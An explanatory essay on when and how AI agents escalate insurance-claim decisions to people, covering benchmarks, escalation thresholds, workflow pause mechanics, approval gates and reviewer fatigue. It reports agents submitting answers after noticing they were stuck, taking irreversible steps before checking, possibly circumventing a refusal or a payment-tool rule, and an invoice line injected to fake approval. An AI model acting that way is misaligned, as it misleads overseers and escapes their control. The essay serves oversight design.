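When an agent is uncertain because it lacks a fact that somebody else has, asking a specific question may be better than handing over the whole case. In the disputed floor claim, the useful question was where the pipe ran, which the plumber could answer in a minute.

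*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at the data company Scale AI (2026), tests whether agents notice such gaps. The researchers took 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks that strong models could already solve, and annotators then hid three to five "blockers" in each one. A blocker is a missing fact, an ambiguous request or a contradiction that the agent cannot resolve by searching or guessing. For example, one database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

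Most blockers become apparent only after the agent has started work. In a test on database questions, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of the blockers when it could see the databases, but only 11 per cent when it could see just the questions. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most blockers.

The agents could ask questions through a tool called ask_human, but another language model, not a person, answered them. If a question targeted a blocker, the model returned the stored answer. Otherwise, it replied that the question was irrelevant. This made the test repeatable, but real colleagues can be busy, vague or mistaken.

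Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of questions that target a real blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent asks about. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that finds four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80 per cent but a precision of only 8 per cent, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5 per cent. Ask-F1 therefore stops agents from scoring well by asking about everything, but it doesn't account for the costs of needless questions and missed gaps. At the insurer, a needless question costs at most $20 and a missed gap may cost $200, so recall should count for more.

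When given all the missing information, the four models in the main experiment solved between 67 and 91 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the type of task. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The full results cover how these four models and six others performed when they had to decide for themselves when to ask.

| Model | Tasks solved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
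|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 36% | 50% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 40% | 49% | 44% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21% | 23% | 42% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 39% | 48% | 43% |
| Kimi-k2.6 | 15% | 62% | 29% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 53% | 25% | 34% |
| Grok-4.20 | 8% | 19% | 28% | 23% |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 7% | 41% | 12% | 19% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 56% | 18% | 28% |

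The drop is partly due to the design, because an agent has to resolve every blocker in a task to pass. Still, no model asked about much more than half of the blockers. GPT-5.3-Codex asked only 1.0 to 1.5 questions per task on average, and usually built its answer on a wrong assumption. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but many were too broad to get an answer. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, so a firm cannot assume that an agent will report a problem it notices.

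Newer models do much better. On the current leaderboard from Scale Labs, Scale AI's benchmark site, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.67, Muse Spark 1.3 scores 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.32. These appear to be percentages of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, because the scores on an earlier Scale Labs page for the same test, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, match that measure.

Some of the improvement may come from training aimed at this skill. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding relevant questions and penalising irrelevant ones. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks. That is encouraging for other kinds of work, but these tests don't establish that the skill carries over to insurance claims. An unattended workflow also gets only one attempt at a payment, so a score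 based on the best of three attempts overstates how well an agent would do.

### When the reviewer is wrong, busy or expensive

The threshold of 0.90 assumed a reviewer who is always right. Shaikh's work drops that assumption, although it concerns a small language model that hands difficult work to a stronger one and not to a person. The method, called Bayesian self-escalation, updates the small model's estimated chance of success as it writes its answer, and hands over if the estimate falls too low. At the last step, the small model should hand over when:

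p < q − (cost of handing over ÷ error cost)

Here q is the probability that the stronger model is right. The same formula works for a person. If the insurer's reviewers decide correctly 95 per cent of the time, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.85. A claim with p = 0.82 should still go to a reviewer. Asking costs $20 plus a 5 per cent chance of a $200 error, which averages $30, while acting costs $36 on average. If reviewers are right only 90 per cent of the time, asking costs $40 on average and the agent should act.

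Shaikh assumes q is the same for every case, and notes that this makes the results look better than they should. A claim that is hard for the agent may also be hard for a reviewer. In the floor claim, a reviewer with only the invoice and the policyholder's letter would have had little advantage over the agent. The review was worthwhile because the reviewer could phone the plumber. Escalation is most valuable when people have experience or access to information that the agent lacks.

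Shaikh's simulations also show how much accuracy depends on calibration. When 30 per cent of the cases the small model would get wrong looked like successes, overall accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent, because the small model kept those cases instead of handing them over. The method has had only an initial test on real models, in which one small coding model handed over to a larger one. Two of Shaikh's three predictions held in that test.

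Reviewers can't always handle every claim below the threshold. Suppose 2,000 of the insurer's claims fall below 0.90 in a month when its two reviewers can handle 1,280. If the insurer keeps the threshold, 720 claims join a backlog, and the formula doesn't account for policyholders' waiting time. The insurer can instead send reviewers the 1,280 claims with the lowest p and let the agent handle the rest. If the highest p among those 1,280 is 0.84, the threshold has in effect fallen to 0.84. A review of a claim at that threshold prevents $32 of expected losses and costs $20, so the insurer has a reason to hire a third reviewer.

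The formula also uses average costs, which can mislead for individual claims:

| Claim | Review cost | Error cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claim | $20 | $200 | 0.90 |
| Disputed claim that takes 45 minutes to review | $60 | $200 | 0.70 |
| Small claim | $20 | $40 | 0.50 |
| Large claim | $20 | $2,000 | 0.99 |

If an error costs less than a review, the threshold is negative and the agent should never ask. That is reasonable for a single small claim, but errors are not always independent. An agent that misreads a policy clause may do so on 300 claims, and reviewing any one of them could expose the problem. A review can therefore save more than the cost of the error on that claim, particularly when the agent is new or the policy wording has just changed. The insurer should review some small claims that the formula would leave to the agent.

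### Triggers that ignore confidence

A fixed trigger sends a case to a person regardless of p. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) combines fixed triggers with a confidence threshold. An agent escalates if its confidence is below the threshold, the action is irreversible, the cost exceeds what it may spend on its own, or the task is outside its defined scope.

Irreversible actions need a trigger because their errors can be expensive. If a mistake would cost the insurer $20,000, the threshold is 0.999. To check that an agent rated at 0.999 makes only one mistake in a thousand, the insurer would need to review thousands of cases of that kind. It may see only a few dozen a year, so it is simpler to have a person review them all.

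A spending limit is less precise, since it sends some claims for review that the agent would have got right. Suppose an error on a claim over $500 costs $600 on average, and the agent is right on 97 per cent of these claims. Acting has an expected cost of $18 and a review costs $20, so the insurer loses $2 on each claim it reviews. If the agent's accuracy is actually 94 per cent, acting has an expected cost of $36 and a review saves $16. The insurer is paying the $2 to protect itself against overestimating the agent's accuracy. The limit should apply to the total paid on a claim, because otherwise two payments of $300 would avoid review.

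An agent that lacks the authority to act should ask first, however confident it is. For example, an insurer's agent may be almost certain that a long-standing customer deserves an exception to her policy, and may even be right, but it should still ask if the insurer has not allowed it to make exceptions.

Fixed triggers also help with the order in which agents act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but a single change makes acting wrong in the other. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 per cent of pairs, and 13 of the 17 passed fewer than half.

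In one kind of failure, the agent took an irreversible step before it noticed the reason to stop. Agents that were asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one cancelled first, found no window seat, and then told the user, who now had no flight, that the rebooking had failed. Asking for help at that point is too late, however well calibrated the agent is. An approval gate before the cancellation, if the agent could not bypass it, would have given a person the chance to ask whether the next flight had a window seat.

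If a firm required human approval for every action that changes a record or moves money, people would have to review every claim. The firm therefore has to reserve approval for actions that are expensive and hard to reverse, and leave the rest to the agent's judgment and later checks.

Some rules that look like fixed triggers still depend on the agent. The insurer's instruction to escalate when documents conflict works only if the agent notices the conflict. Liu and colleagues include a task in which a file's data gives its version as 2024 but an official register gives 2025. Some models stopped and asked, while others went ahead. Finishing the work counted as a failure even when the model also told the user about the problem. The insurer's $500 limit is more dependable because the engine reads the amount itself. It would have triggered escalation of the $600 floor claim even if the agent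 had overlooked the plumber's remark about corrosion, but it would have let through a $450 claim with the same invoice.

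## How a workflow pauses for a person and resumes

When a workflow needs a person's decision, it has to stop, save its state, send the case to a reviewer and resume with the answer. This can take minutes or weeks. A fault can leave a case stuck, misdirect the reviewer's answer or send a payment twice. Vendors document in detail how most of these steps should work, but not how well customers configure them.

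### Stopping and saving the case

The workflow has to pause before a side effect, meaning a change outside the workflow such as a payment or a letter. In the disputed $600 claim for the floor, the engine has to stop before the agent pays or refuses the policyholder. If the agent has already emailed her that the policy covers the damage, a reviewer who disagrees has to retract that promise as well as decide the claim.

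LangGraph, a framework for building agents, lets a developer put the pause inside a tool, such as one that makes payments. According to its maker, LangChain, the tool pauses whenever the agent calls it, and a person can approve, edit or cancel the call. A pause elsewhere in the workflow applies only when a run passes through that point.

LangGraph pauses a workflow by raising an exception, a signal that interrupts running code. Programmers often wrap unreliable code in an error handler that catches every exception. If the wrapped code includes the pause, the handler catches that signal too, and the workflow doesn't stop for approval.

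When a workflow pauses, the software saves its state, including the agent's results so far and its position in the process. LangGraph saves this state under an identifier and waits indefinitely. Whoever resumes the workflow has to supply the same identifier, because a new one starts the workflow over with no saved state. State held only in memory is lost when the computer restarts, so LangChain recommends durable storage, such as a database, for live systems.

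Step Functions, a workflow engine from Amazon Web Services (AWS), issues a token when it pauses, and an approval application returns the token with the reviewer's answer. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* also warns that AgentCore Runtime, another AWS service, ends a session after 15 minutes if the code waiting for a reviewer blocks the service's health check. The session may therefore end before the reviewer answers.

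### Getting the case to the right person

The engine then creates a task on a reviewer's list. In UiPath's products, a small application displays the task and collects the answer. The version 2.2510 edition of UiPath's *Escalations* warns that opening a task requires a free runtime, the capacity to run one automation. If the robots are using all the runtimes, the task fails to load, so reviewers could be unable to open tasks when the robots are busiest.

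The current edition of UiPath's *Escalations* lists six ways to choose the reviewer. Four of them reached customers on UiPath's dedicated cloud on 21 August 2026, according to its *Agents release notes* (2026). A firm can name one person, who may be away. It can offer the task to a group, whose members may each leave it to the others. It can also assign the task to the group member with the fewest pending tasks, though this counts a two-minute receipt the same as a three-hour dispute.

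UiPath also lets the agent infer who should receive the case, then checks the result against the firm's directory. The check confirms that the person exists, but not that she has authority to approve $600. If the agent can't find a valid recipient, the software creates the task without an assignee. UiPath recommends a fixed recipient, or one supplied by the workflow, when the firm needs guaranteed routing.

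AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sending the reviewer the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the run. AWS also advises saving this information before sending the notification, so that it is available when the reviewer looks. For approvals by email, it suggests a temporary link, though the link could expire before the reviewer opens it.

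In UiPath's escalations, the agent fills in the task's fields, guided by the developer's descriptions. An agent that overlooked the plumber's remark about corrosion would probably leave it out of the summary too, so the engine should attach the invoice to the task as well.

The record of the decision should show who decided, when, why and exactly what they approved. The software also has to act on the decision correctly. In UiPath, developers set each possible outcome either to end the agent's run or to let it continue with the reviewer's input. If the insurer let the run continue after a refusal, the agent would treat the refusal as new information and might look for another way to settle the claim.

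UiPath can also reuse a stored decision when a comparable case arises. This saves reviews, but defining "comparable" too broadly can lead to wrong decisions. The reviewer paid the floor claim because the pipe ran inside a wall. If her decision settled every later claim that mentioned corrosion, the insurer would also pay for visible leaks that the policy excludes. AWS advises limiting each standing approval to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and keeping it revocable.

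### Resuming without repeating

Facts can change while a case waits. LangChain advises developers to recheck prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause, before the workflow changes anything. If the supervisor approves the $600 payment after three weeks, a colleague may already have paid the claim, or the flooring firm may have raised its price to $680. The engine should check for an earlier payment and request new approval if the amount has changed, because the supervisor approved only $600.

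Resuming a workflow can also repeat actions, because LangGraph restarts the paused step from its beginning, not from the line where it stopped. Suppose one step sends the policyholder a $100 advance and then asks the reviewer three questions, pausing at each. The step sends $100 on the first run and again after each answer, for a total of $400.

LangGraph also matches answers to questions by their order within the step. Suppose a step asks whether the pipe was hidden and then whether to pay. If the code skips the first question when it restarts, LangGraph can apply the "yes" about the pipe to the payment question.

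The insurer can prevent repeated payments by making the action idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. It could give each payment a reference made from the claim number and the purpose of the payment, and have the payment system reject any reference it has already processed. The reference must stay the same on every attempt, because if the agent generates a new one, the payment system will treat the retry as a separate payment.

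Developers can also move the payment after the pause or into a separate step. In the forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer complained that having to split steps "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime". Even with the step split, the workflow can still fail between payment and confirmation, so the payment system still has to recognise the reference on a retry.

### When nobody answers

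If no reviewer responds, a workflow can keep waiting, reassign the task, cancel the action or proceed by default, and product documentation describes all four. LangGraph waits unless the developer adds another behaviour, and Oracle's *Setting Task Expiry* includes an option for tasks that never expire. In both cases, the task stays paused until somebody notices it.

Reassignment sends the task to someone else, such as a supervisor (Infor, *Time out tab*). According to UiPath's *Configure task timer*, a task has no timer after reassignment, so it can wait indefinitely if the second person also ignores it. UiPath can send an alert instead of reassigning the task, but it sends no notification if the task has no assignee. Its timers can run from 15 minutes to 90 days. UiPath does not show reviewers the timers that measure how long a task has waited for an assignee.

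AWS describes blocking the operation as the typical safe fallback. Nintex's *Automatically complete tasks* instead lets a designer choose the outcome that the software applies if the assignee doesn't respond in time. UiPath's timer can also complete a task automatically. If the chosen outcome is approval, the firm's records should show that nobody consented.

The safe choice depends on how much harm the delay does. Suppose the time limit on the floor claim has passed, and the agent proposes to pay, with an 80 per cent chance of being right. The usual reviewer will be free in five days, but a colleague could take the case tomorrow. As before, a review costs $20 and is always right, and a wrong decision costs $200.

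In one version of the claim, the floor is dry and each day's delay costs $1 in inconvenience. In the other, water is still spreading under the boards, the policyholder can't afford repairs until the insurer pays, and each day adds $50 of damage.

| If nobody answers | Expected cost, dry floor | Expected cost, wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Wait five days for the usual reviewer | $25 | $270 |
| Reassign to a colleague for tomorrow | $21 | $70 |
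| Cancel the payment and refuse the claim | $160 | $160 plus further damage |
| Pay by default | $40 | $40 |

Reassignment is cheapest for the dry floor, and payment is cheapest for the wet one. Waiting five days for the review is worthwhile only if each day's delay costs less than $4. Blocking the action is the worst choice for the dry floor because it leaves the policyholder without money that the insurer probably owes her. Blocking would be sensible if the agent had asked to delete her records, since a blocked deletion usually does little harm.

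These figures include the policyholder's losses. If the insurer counted only its own costs, delay would look almost free. The insurer could also pay $100 for drying straight away and leave the rest for the reviewer, an option not shown in the table. This would stop most of the damage while putting only $100 at risk.

### A proposed set of messages

When an agent hasn't decided a case, a firm may be unable to tell whether the agent declined to decide or failed. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), who work at the firm Brightbeam AI, propose a shared format for messages between people and agents that would record the difference. The protocol is a public draft with two implementations that pass the same tests. There is no evidence yet that it improves decisions, and Shahid and colleagues leave comparative workplace studies to future work.

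| Message in CHAP | Content | Possible use in the floor claim |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | A statement that the agent should not decide, with a category such as insufficient evidence or a limit on its authority | The agent reports insufficient evidence, and the software opens an escalation |
| Question (a "whisper") | A narrow question with fixed answers, a deadline and a default | The agent asks whether the pipe was hidden; if nobody answers by 5 pm, the claim goes to full review |
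| Handoff | A proposal to transfer open tasks, with a note | A reviewer ending her shift passes on the claim and notes that the plumber will ring at nine |

The default answer to a question need not be approval. In one of the paper's examples, a personnel department's bot asks whether parental leave for adoption follows the same rules as for birth. If nobody answers, it treats the matter as needing case-by-case review.

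In another invented example, a claimant tells a British motor insurer that he was driving to his mother's funeral when the collision happened. The agent sends a message requiring a senior handler to review the claim within four hours, whatever its size. CHAP can carry that deadline and record whether the insurer met it, but the insurer must still have a senior handler available and decide what happens if nobody is.

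CHAP also rejects a message whose identifier it has already received. This would stop a copied approval from taking effect twice, but it would not stop a restarted step that creates a new message for the same payment. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol can't protect against a person who approves something without reading it.

### Which actions should pause

AWS, a vendor, recommends sorting actions by impact and reversibility into three tiers, which its products can enforce. "Autonomous" actions are low-risk and reversible, and go ahead without a person. "Notify" actions are medium-risk and also go ahead, but an operator is told. "Approve" actions are high-risk or irreversible, and wait until a person approves them.

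The tiers are meant to prevent mistakes that AWS lists as anti-patterns. Reviewing every action in the same way delays routine work or lets serious actions through. Without clear criteria for escalation, some risky actions proceed while harmless ones wait for review. Agents with no timeout or fallback stall when reviewers are away. In its security guidance, AWS also warns against showing reviewers only the proposed action, without the reasoning or data behind it.

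The notify tier protects a firm only if somebody reads the notifications. If the imaginary insurer put 8,000 routine payments a month in this tier and each notification took a minute to read, its two reviewers would spend 133 of their combined 320 hours reading notifications. If they stopped reading them, those payments would in effect be autonomous.

AWS's security guidance also suggests a stricter baseline. Under it, an agent can read data freely but needs one reviewer for low-risk changes and stricter approval for financial transactions and messages to outsiders. Applied literally, this would require people to review almost every insurance claim, since nearly all end in a payment or a letter. AWS leaves the details to each firm's risk policy, so the insurer would have to decide which payments are small enough to go ahead without review.

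However the tiers are defined, AWS advises against letting a language model make the final decision on which one applies. If the model reads the same documents as the agent, someone could mislead it by adding a line to an invoice saying that the insurer has already approved it. AWS recommends using fixed rules to determine the tier, with a model's opinion as an optional input that the rules check.

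### Rules in prompts and rules in software

A firm can write "ask a supervisor before paying more than $500" in the agent's prompt, but the model may overlook the rule or misinterpret it. If the firm builds the limit into the software that makes the payment, a payment over $500 can't go through until the supervisor approves it, whatever the model does.

In UiPath, either a prompt or a fixed rule can trigger an escalation to a person. Standard escalations use a prompt, and UiPath suggests telling the agent to request confirmation before it uses a particular tool. UiPath's *Custom guardrails* describes fixed rules that the software checks before or after a tool runs. A rule can test a number, text or a true-or-false value, and the software can then block the tool or escalate to a person.

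A model can misinterpret a rule in its prompt. In the floor claim, the agent might treat the reviewer's decision to pay as the supervisor's consent. The agent can also lose the rule during a long run if the software shortens earlier text to make room for more, as in the deleted inbox case described later. If the insurer made 400 payments a month of more than $500 each, and the agent followed the rule 99 per cent of the time, four payments a month would go out without consent.

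*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a prompt is not an enforcement point, because a model complies with it only with some probability. An independent control has to be able to refuse the action and leave a record. According to the paper, training models to follow instructions is still useful because it reduces the number of forbidden actions the control has to stop.

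Enforced rules can have gaps too. A UiPath guardrail takes effect only when all its rules are met, so if the insurer combined "amount over $500" with "water damage", a $600 phone claim would pass without approval. The check also has to run before the payment. UiPath's *Agent Tool Guardrail Escalation App* can show a reviewer a tool's inputs before the call or its outputs afterwards, but by the time there are outputs, the money has been sent. And if the agent has another way to pay, such as a login to the bank's website, a rule on the payment tool won't stop it from paying that way.

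Prompt rules are still useful for conditions that ordinary software can't test, such as whether an invoice contradicts a letter. The insurer can prompt the agent to look for conflicts and use an enforced limit to contain the damage when it misses one.

### How often designers add an approval step

The n8n study by Tang and colleagues found that such approval steps are rare in public templates. The researchers removed duplicates and templates with no working logic, followed paths of up to six steps from each model to an external action, and put each of the 6,003 workflows in one class.

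| Class of control | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic-gated: the output passes through a condition, parser or similar step before an action | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Automated action: the output reaches an action directly | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| Low autonomy: no path to an external action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| Human-gated: a person approves on at least one path | 167 | 2.78% |
| Unresolved: no model step that the method could trace | 372 | 6.20% |

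Of the 4,268 workflows where the researchers found a path to an external action, only 167 (3.9 per cent) had a human gate, so the low overall share is not due only to workflows that do nothing external.

The classification can understate automation. A workflow with one direct path and another through a parser counts as logic-gated, even though the parser may only reformat the text. The classification may also understate human control. One of the study's examples sorts incoming email and saves replies as Gmail drafts, so a person decides whether to send them, but the method would probably not count this as approval. A manual check of 200 workflows supported the path tracing.

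In one template with a selective gate, a user uploads an invoice to Slack, a model extracts the amounts and the supplier, and code checks for duplicates and compares the invoice with a database. If the match is ambiguous, the workflow sends a Slack message and waits for a person to mark the invoice as paid or unpaid, or to archive it. These checks catch malformed or duplicate data, but a plausible wrong amount could still pass without review.

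The templates also rarely stop when something fails. Tang and colleagues found error handling in 1,829 workflows, but could link it to a model's output in only 684 (11 per cent of the sample). Designers mostly used settings within a step, such as retrying (1,854 cases) or continuing after an error (2,608 cases, a count that includes other error settings). They used a step that stops the workflow with an error in only 111 cases.

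## How well people review what is escalated to them

An escalation helps only if a reviewer has time for the case and notices what is wrong with it. The imaginary insurer's two reviewers can do 1,280 reviews a month, but claims would face long waits well before the workload reached that figure. The easiest way to shorten the wait is to spend less time on each claim.

### How long a case waits

A standard model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait. It assumes that cases arrive at random, that review times vary randomly around the 15-minute average, and that each case goes to whichever reviewer is free first. If ρ is the share of the reviewers' time in use, then:

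mean wait = 15 minutes × ρ² ÷ (1 − ρ²)

With 1,000 escalations a month, ρ is 1,000 ÷ 1,280, or 0.78. Its square is 0.61, so the mean wait is 15 × 0.61 ÷ 0.39, or about 23.5 minutes.

| Escalations a month | Reviewers' time in use | Mean wait before the review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 1,000 | 78% | 23.5 minutes |
| 1,200 | 94% | 109 minutes |
| 1,250 | 98% | 309 minutes |
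| 1,280 | 100% | Never settles |

Increasing escalations by a fifth, from 1,000 to 1,200, makes the wait more than four times as long. At 1,280, the reviewers have no spare capacity. They lose time whenever their list is empty and can't make it up in the next rush, so the average wait keeps growing.

These are working minutes, so a claim that arrives on Friday evening also waits through the weekend. Real escalations also arrive in clusters. For example, an outage of the document store could send 200 claims to the reviewers, which would occupy both of them for about three working days.

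A third reviewer at $80 an hour would cost the insurer $12,800 a month and cut the wait at 1,200 escalations from 109 minutes to about 5. If the two existing reviewers instead stopped phoning plumbers and took 12 minutes per claim, the wait would fall to about 15 minutes at no extra cost. A report on waiting times would show a large improvement but not the skipped calls.

### Accepting a wrong recommendation

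Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. A related problem, complacency, is inadequate monitoring of a system that usually works. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, which draws on a 2010 paper by Parasuraman and Manzey, attributes both to poor monitoring, in which inattention plays a central role. People tend to choose the option that takes the least mental effort, and agreeing usually takes less effort than checking. Both problems tend to get worse when people have a lot of work.

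Expertise only partly protects reviewers from following wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 40 mammograms with an AI system's suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

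Other studies have found less automation bias, or none. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that suited their work. Several of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on identifying aircraft, and found automation bias rates below 10 per cent in both samples.

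The survey suggests that people may defer to AI mostly when they have no incentive to check. A lack of incentive can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists in Dratsch's study were doing a version of their own job. But the survey still gives the insurer a reason to tell reviewers how their decisions turned out and to judge them on more than speed.

The effort needed to disagree also affects how well people review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If the insurer's reviewers can approve a claim with one click but have to write a paragraph to overrule the agent, some will approve claims they doubt.

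Even people who are trying to find errors miss many of them. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in some AI ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 per cent of two-point errors and 55 per cent of four-point errors. The insurer's reviewers would similarly be more likely to notice $180 entered as $1,800 than as $280.

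### When errors are rare

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues first examined it in 2005, with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when 1 per cent did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

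Researchers have proposed several reasons why people miss rare targets. One is that people get into the habit of answering "nothing here" and begin to answer too soon. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses to drifting attention. They base this on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 per cent of trials.

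The low-prevalence effect means that a better agent can make its remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose the insurer's reviewers check 1,000 recommendations a month and miss errors at the same rates as Wolfe's participants. (Reading a claim is not the same as searching an image, so these rates are only an illustration.)

| | Poor agent | Good agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 500 | 10 |
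| Share that reviewers miss | 7% | 30% |
| Errors missed | 35 | 3 |
| Errors caught | 465 | 7 |
| Losses prevented, at $200 an error | $93,000 | $1,400 |
| Cost of the reviews | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The insurer is still much better off with the good agent, since only 3 errors get through instead of 35. But the reviews now cost far more than they save, and a manager who expected reviewers to keep catching 93 per cent of errors would be wrong. This mistake matters most if the insurer relied on that rate when it let the agent handle larger claims, where one missed error might cost $20,000.

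The good agent's errors are probably also harder to spot individually, because it no longer makes obvious mistakes and those that remain tend to be in files that look complete. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people are also more likely to become complacent with highly reliable systems, and in one study they detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even then, they detected fewer than people who did the task without automation.

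How often reviewers see an error also depends on why a claim reached them. If a well-calibrated agent escalates every claim below the 0.90 threshold, more than one in ten of the decisions it proposes on those claims will be wrong. Errors are then common enough to keep reviewers alert, and the greater danger is that they accept the agent's recommendation. A supervisor who must approve all payments over $500 may see 97 correct proposals for every three wrong ones. Random samples of completed work can contain even fewer errors.

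### Approving an agent's actions

People who approve many actions in a row may start to approve them without looking, which is called approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Perplexity and Anthropic, which sell agents, both identify it as a core vulnerability, and that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause it on purpose. For example, a fraudster could send an insurer dozens of trivial claims before the one that matters.

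Much of the evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, researchers compared users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action approved automatically about 20 per cent of the time. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

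Anthropic's researchers take this as a sign that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by monitoring it and stepping in when necessary rather than approving each action. That may be true of some users, but those who approve everything automatically are never asked for approval, so interrupting is the main way they can stop the agent. Interruptions could therefore increase even if people were watching no more closely. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

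Most interruptions also don't seem to be about danger. People most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by interruptions because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Claude itself classified the interruptions. This kind of monitoring also requires somebody at the screen, and nobody is there to interrupt the insurer's agent if it works through claims overnight.

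Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment that measured whether people notice a dangerous action when asked to approve it. In a test environment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

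Anthropic published this test to support a product that reduces the number of prompts, so it had an interest in the result. The participants knew they were in a study and weren't working on their own projects. Developers who could lose a real database might look more carefully. But the low stakes don't easily explain why people did worse later in the session, since they had just as little to lose at the beginning.

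Anthropic found that real users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents. Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so the high approval rate does not by itself prove that nobody reads the prompts. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Still, a plan gives them something to judge, which a single command often does not.

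*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had allowed all actions without prompts, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code hidden in the script to run. An insurance supervisor who sees only "Pay $600 on this claim?" has the same problem.

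A record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that an agent is reliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners, in interviews and a survey, described giving up on reviewing information because they were short of time, tired or had too much of it. The paper warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If the insurer removed an approval gate because supervisors had approved the last 500 payments, it might be relying on approvals that supervisors gave without properly checking the payments.

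### Two mistakes at Citigroup

People also miss expensive errors when no AI agent is involved. In August 2020, Citibank, which administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders an interest payment. It also sent them the principal, which was not yet due. Three people had approved the transaction. To keep the principal at the bank, they had to change three settings in the payment software, but they changed only one. According to the trial court, all three believed that changing one was enough.

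Some of the lenders kept about $500 million, and in February 2021 the trial court allowed them to. The appeal court overturned that decision in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). The judges held that the transfer was unusual enough to have alerted the lenders to a mistake, according to *2nd Circ Gives Citi Win in 500m Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022), a report hosted by the law firm Mayer Brown. Citibank settled with all ten lenders in December 2022 (Law360, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*).

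If three approvers each missed 30 per cent of errors independently, only 2.7 per cent would get past all three. The Revlon approvers were not independent, because they shared a false belief about the software, and a fourth approver with the same belief would not have helped. Someone who had never seen the settings would probably have noticed the problem at once by comparing the total leaving the bank with the interest due.

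The other mistake happened at Citigroup's London trading firm on 2 May 2022. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes how a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of shares typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares.

The firm had two kinds of control at this stage. A trader could override a soft block but not a hard block.

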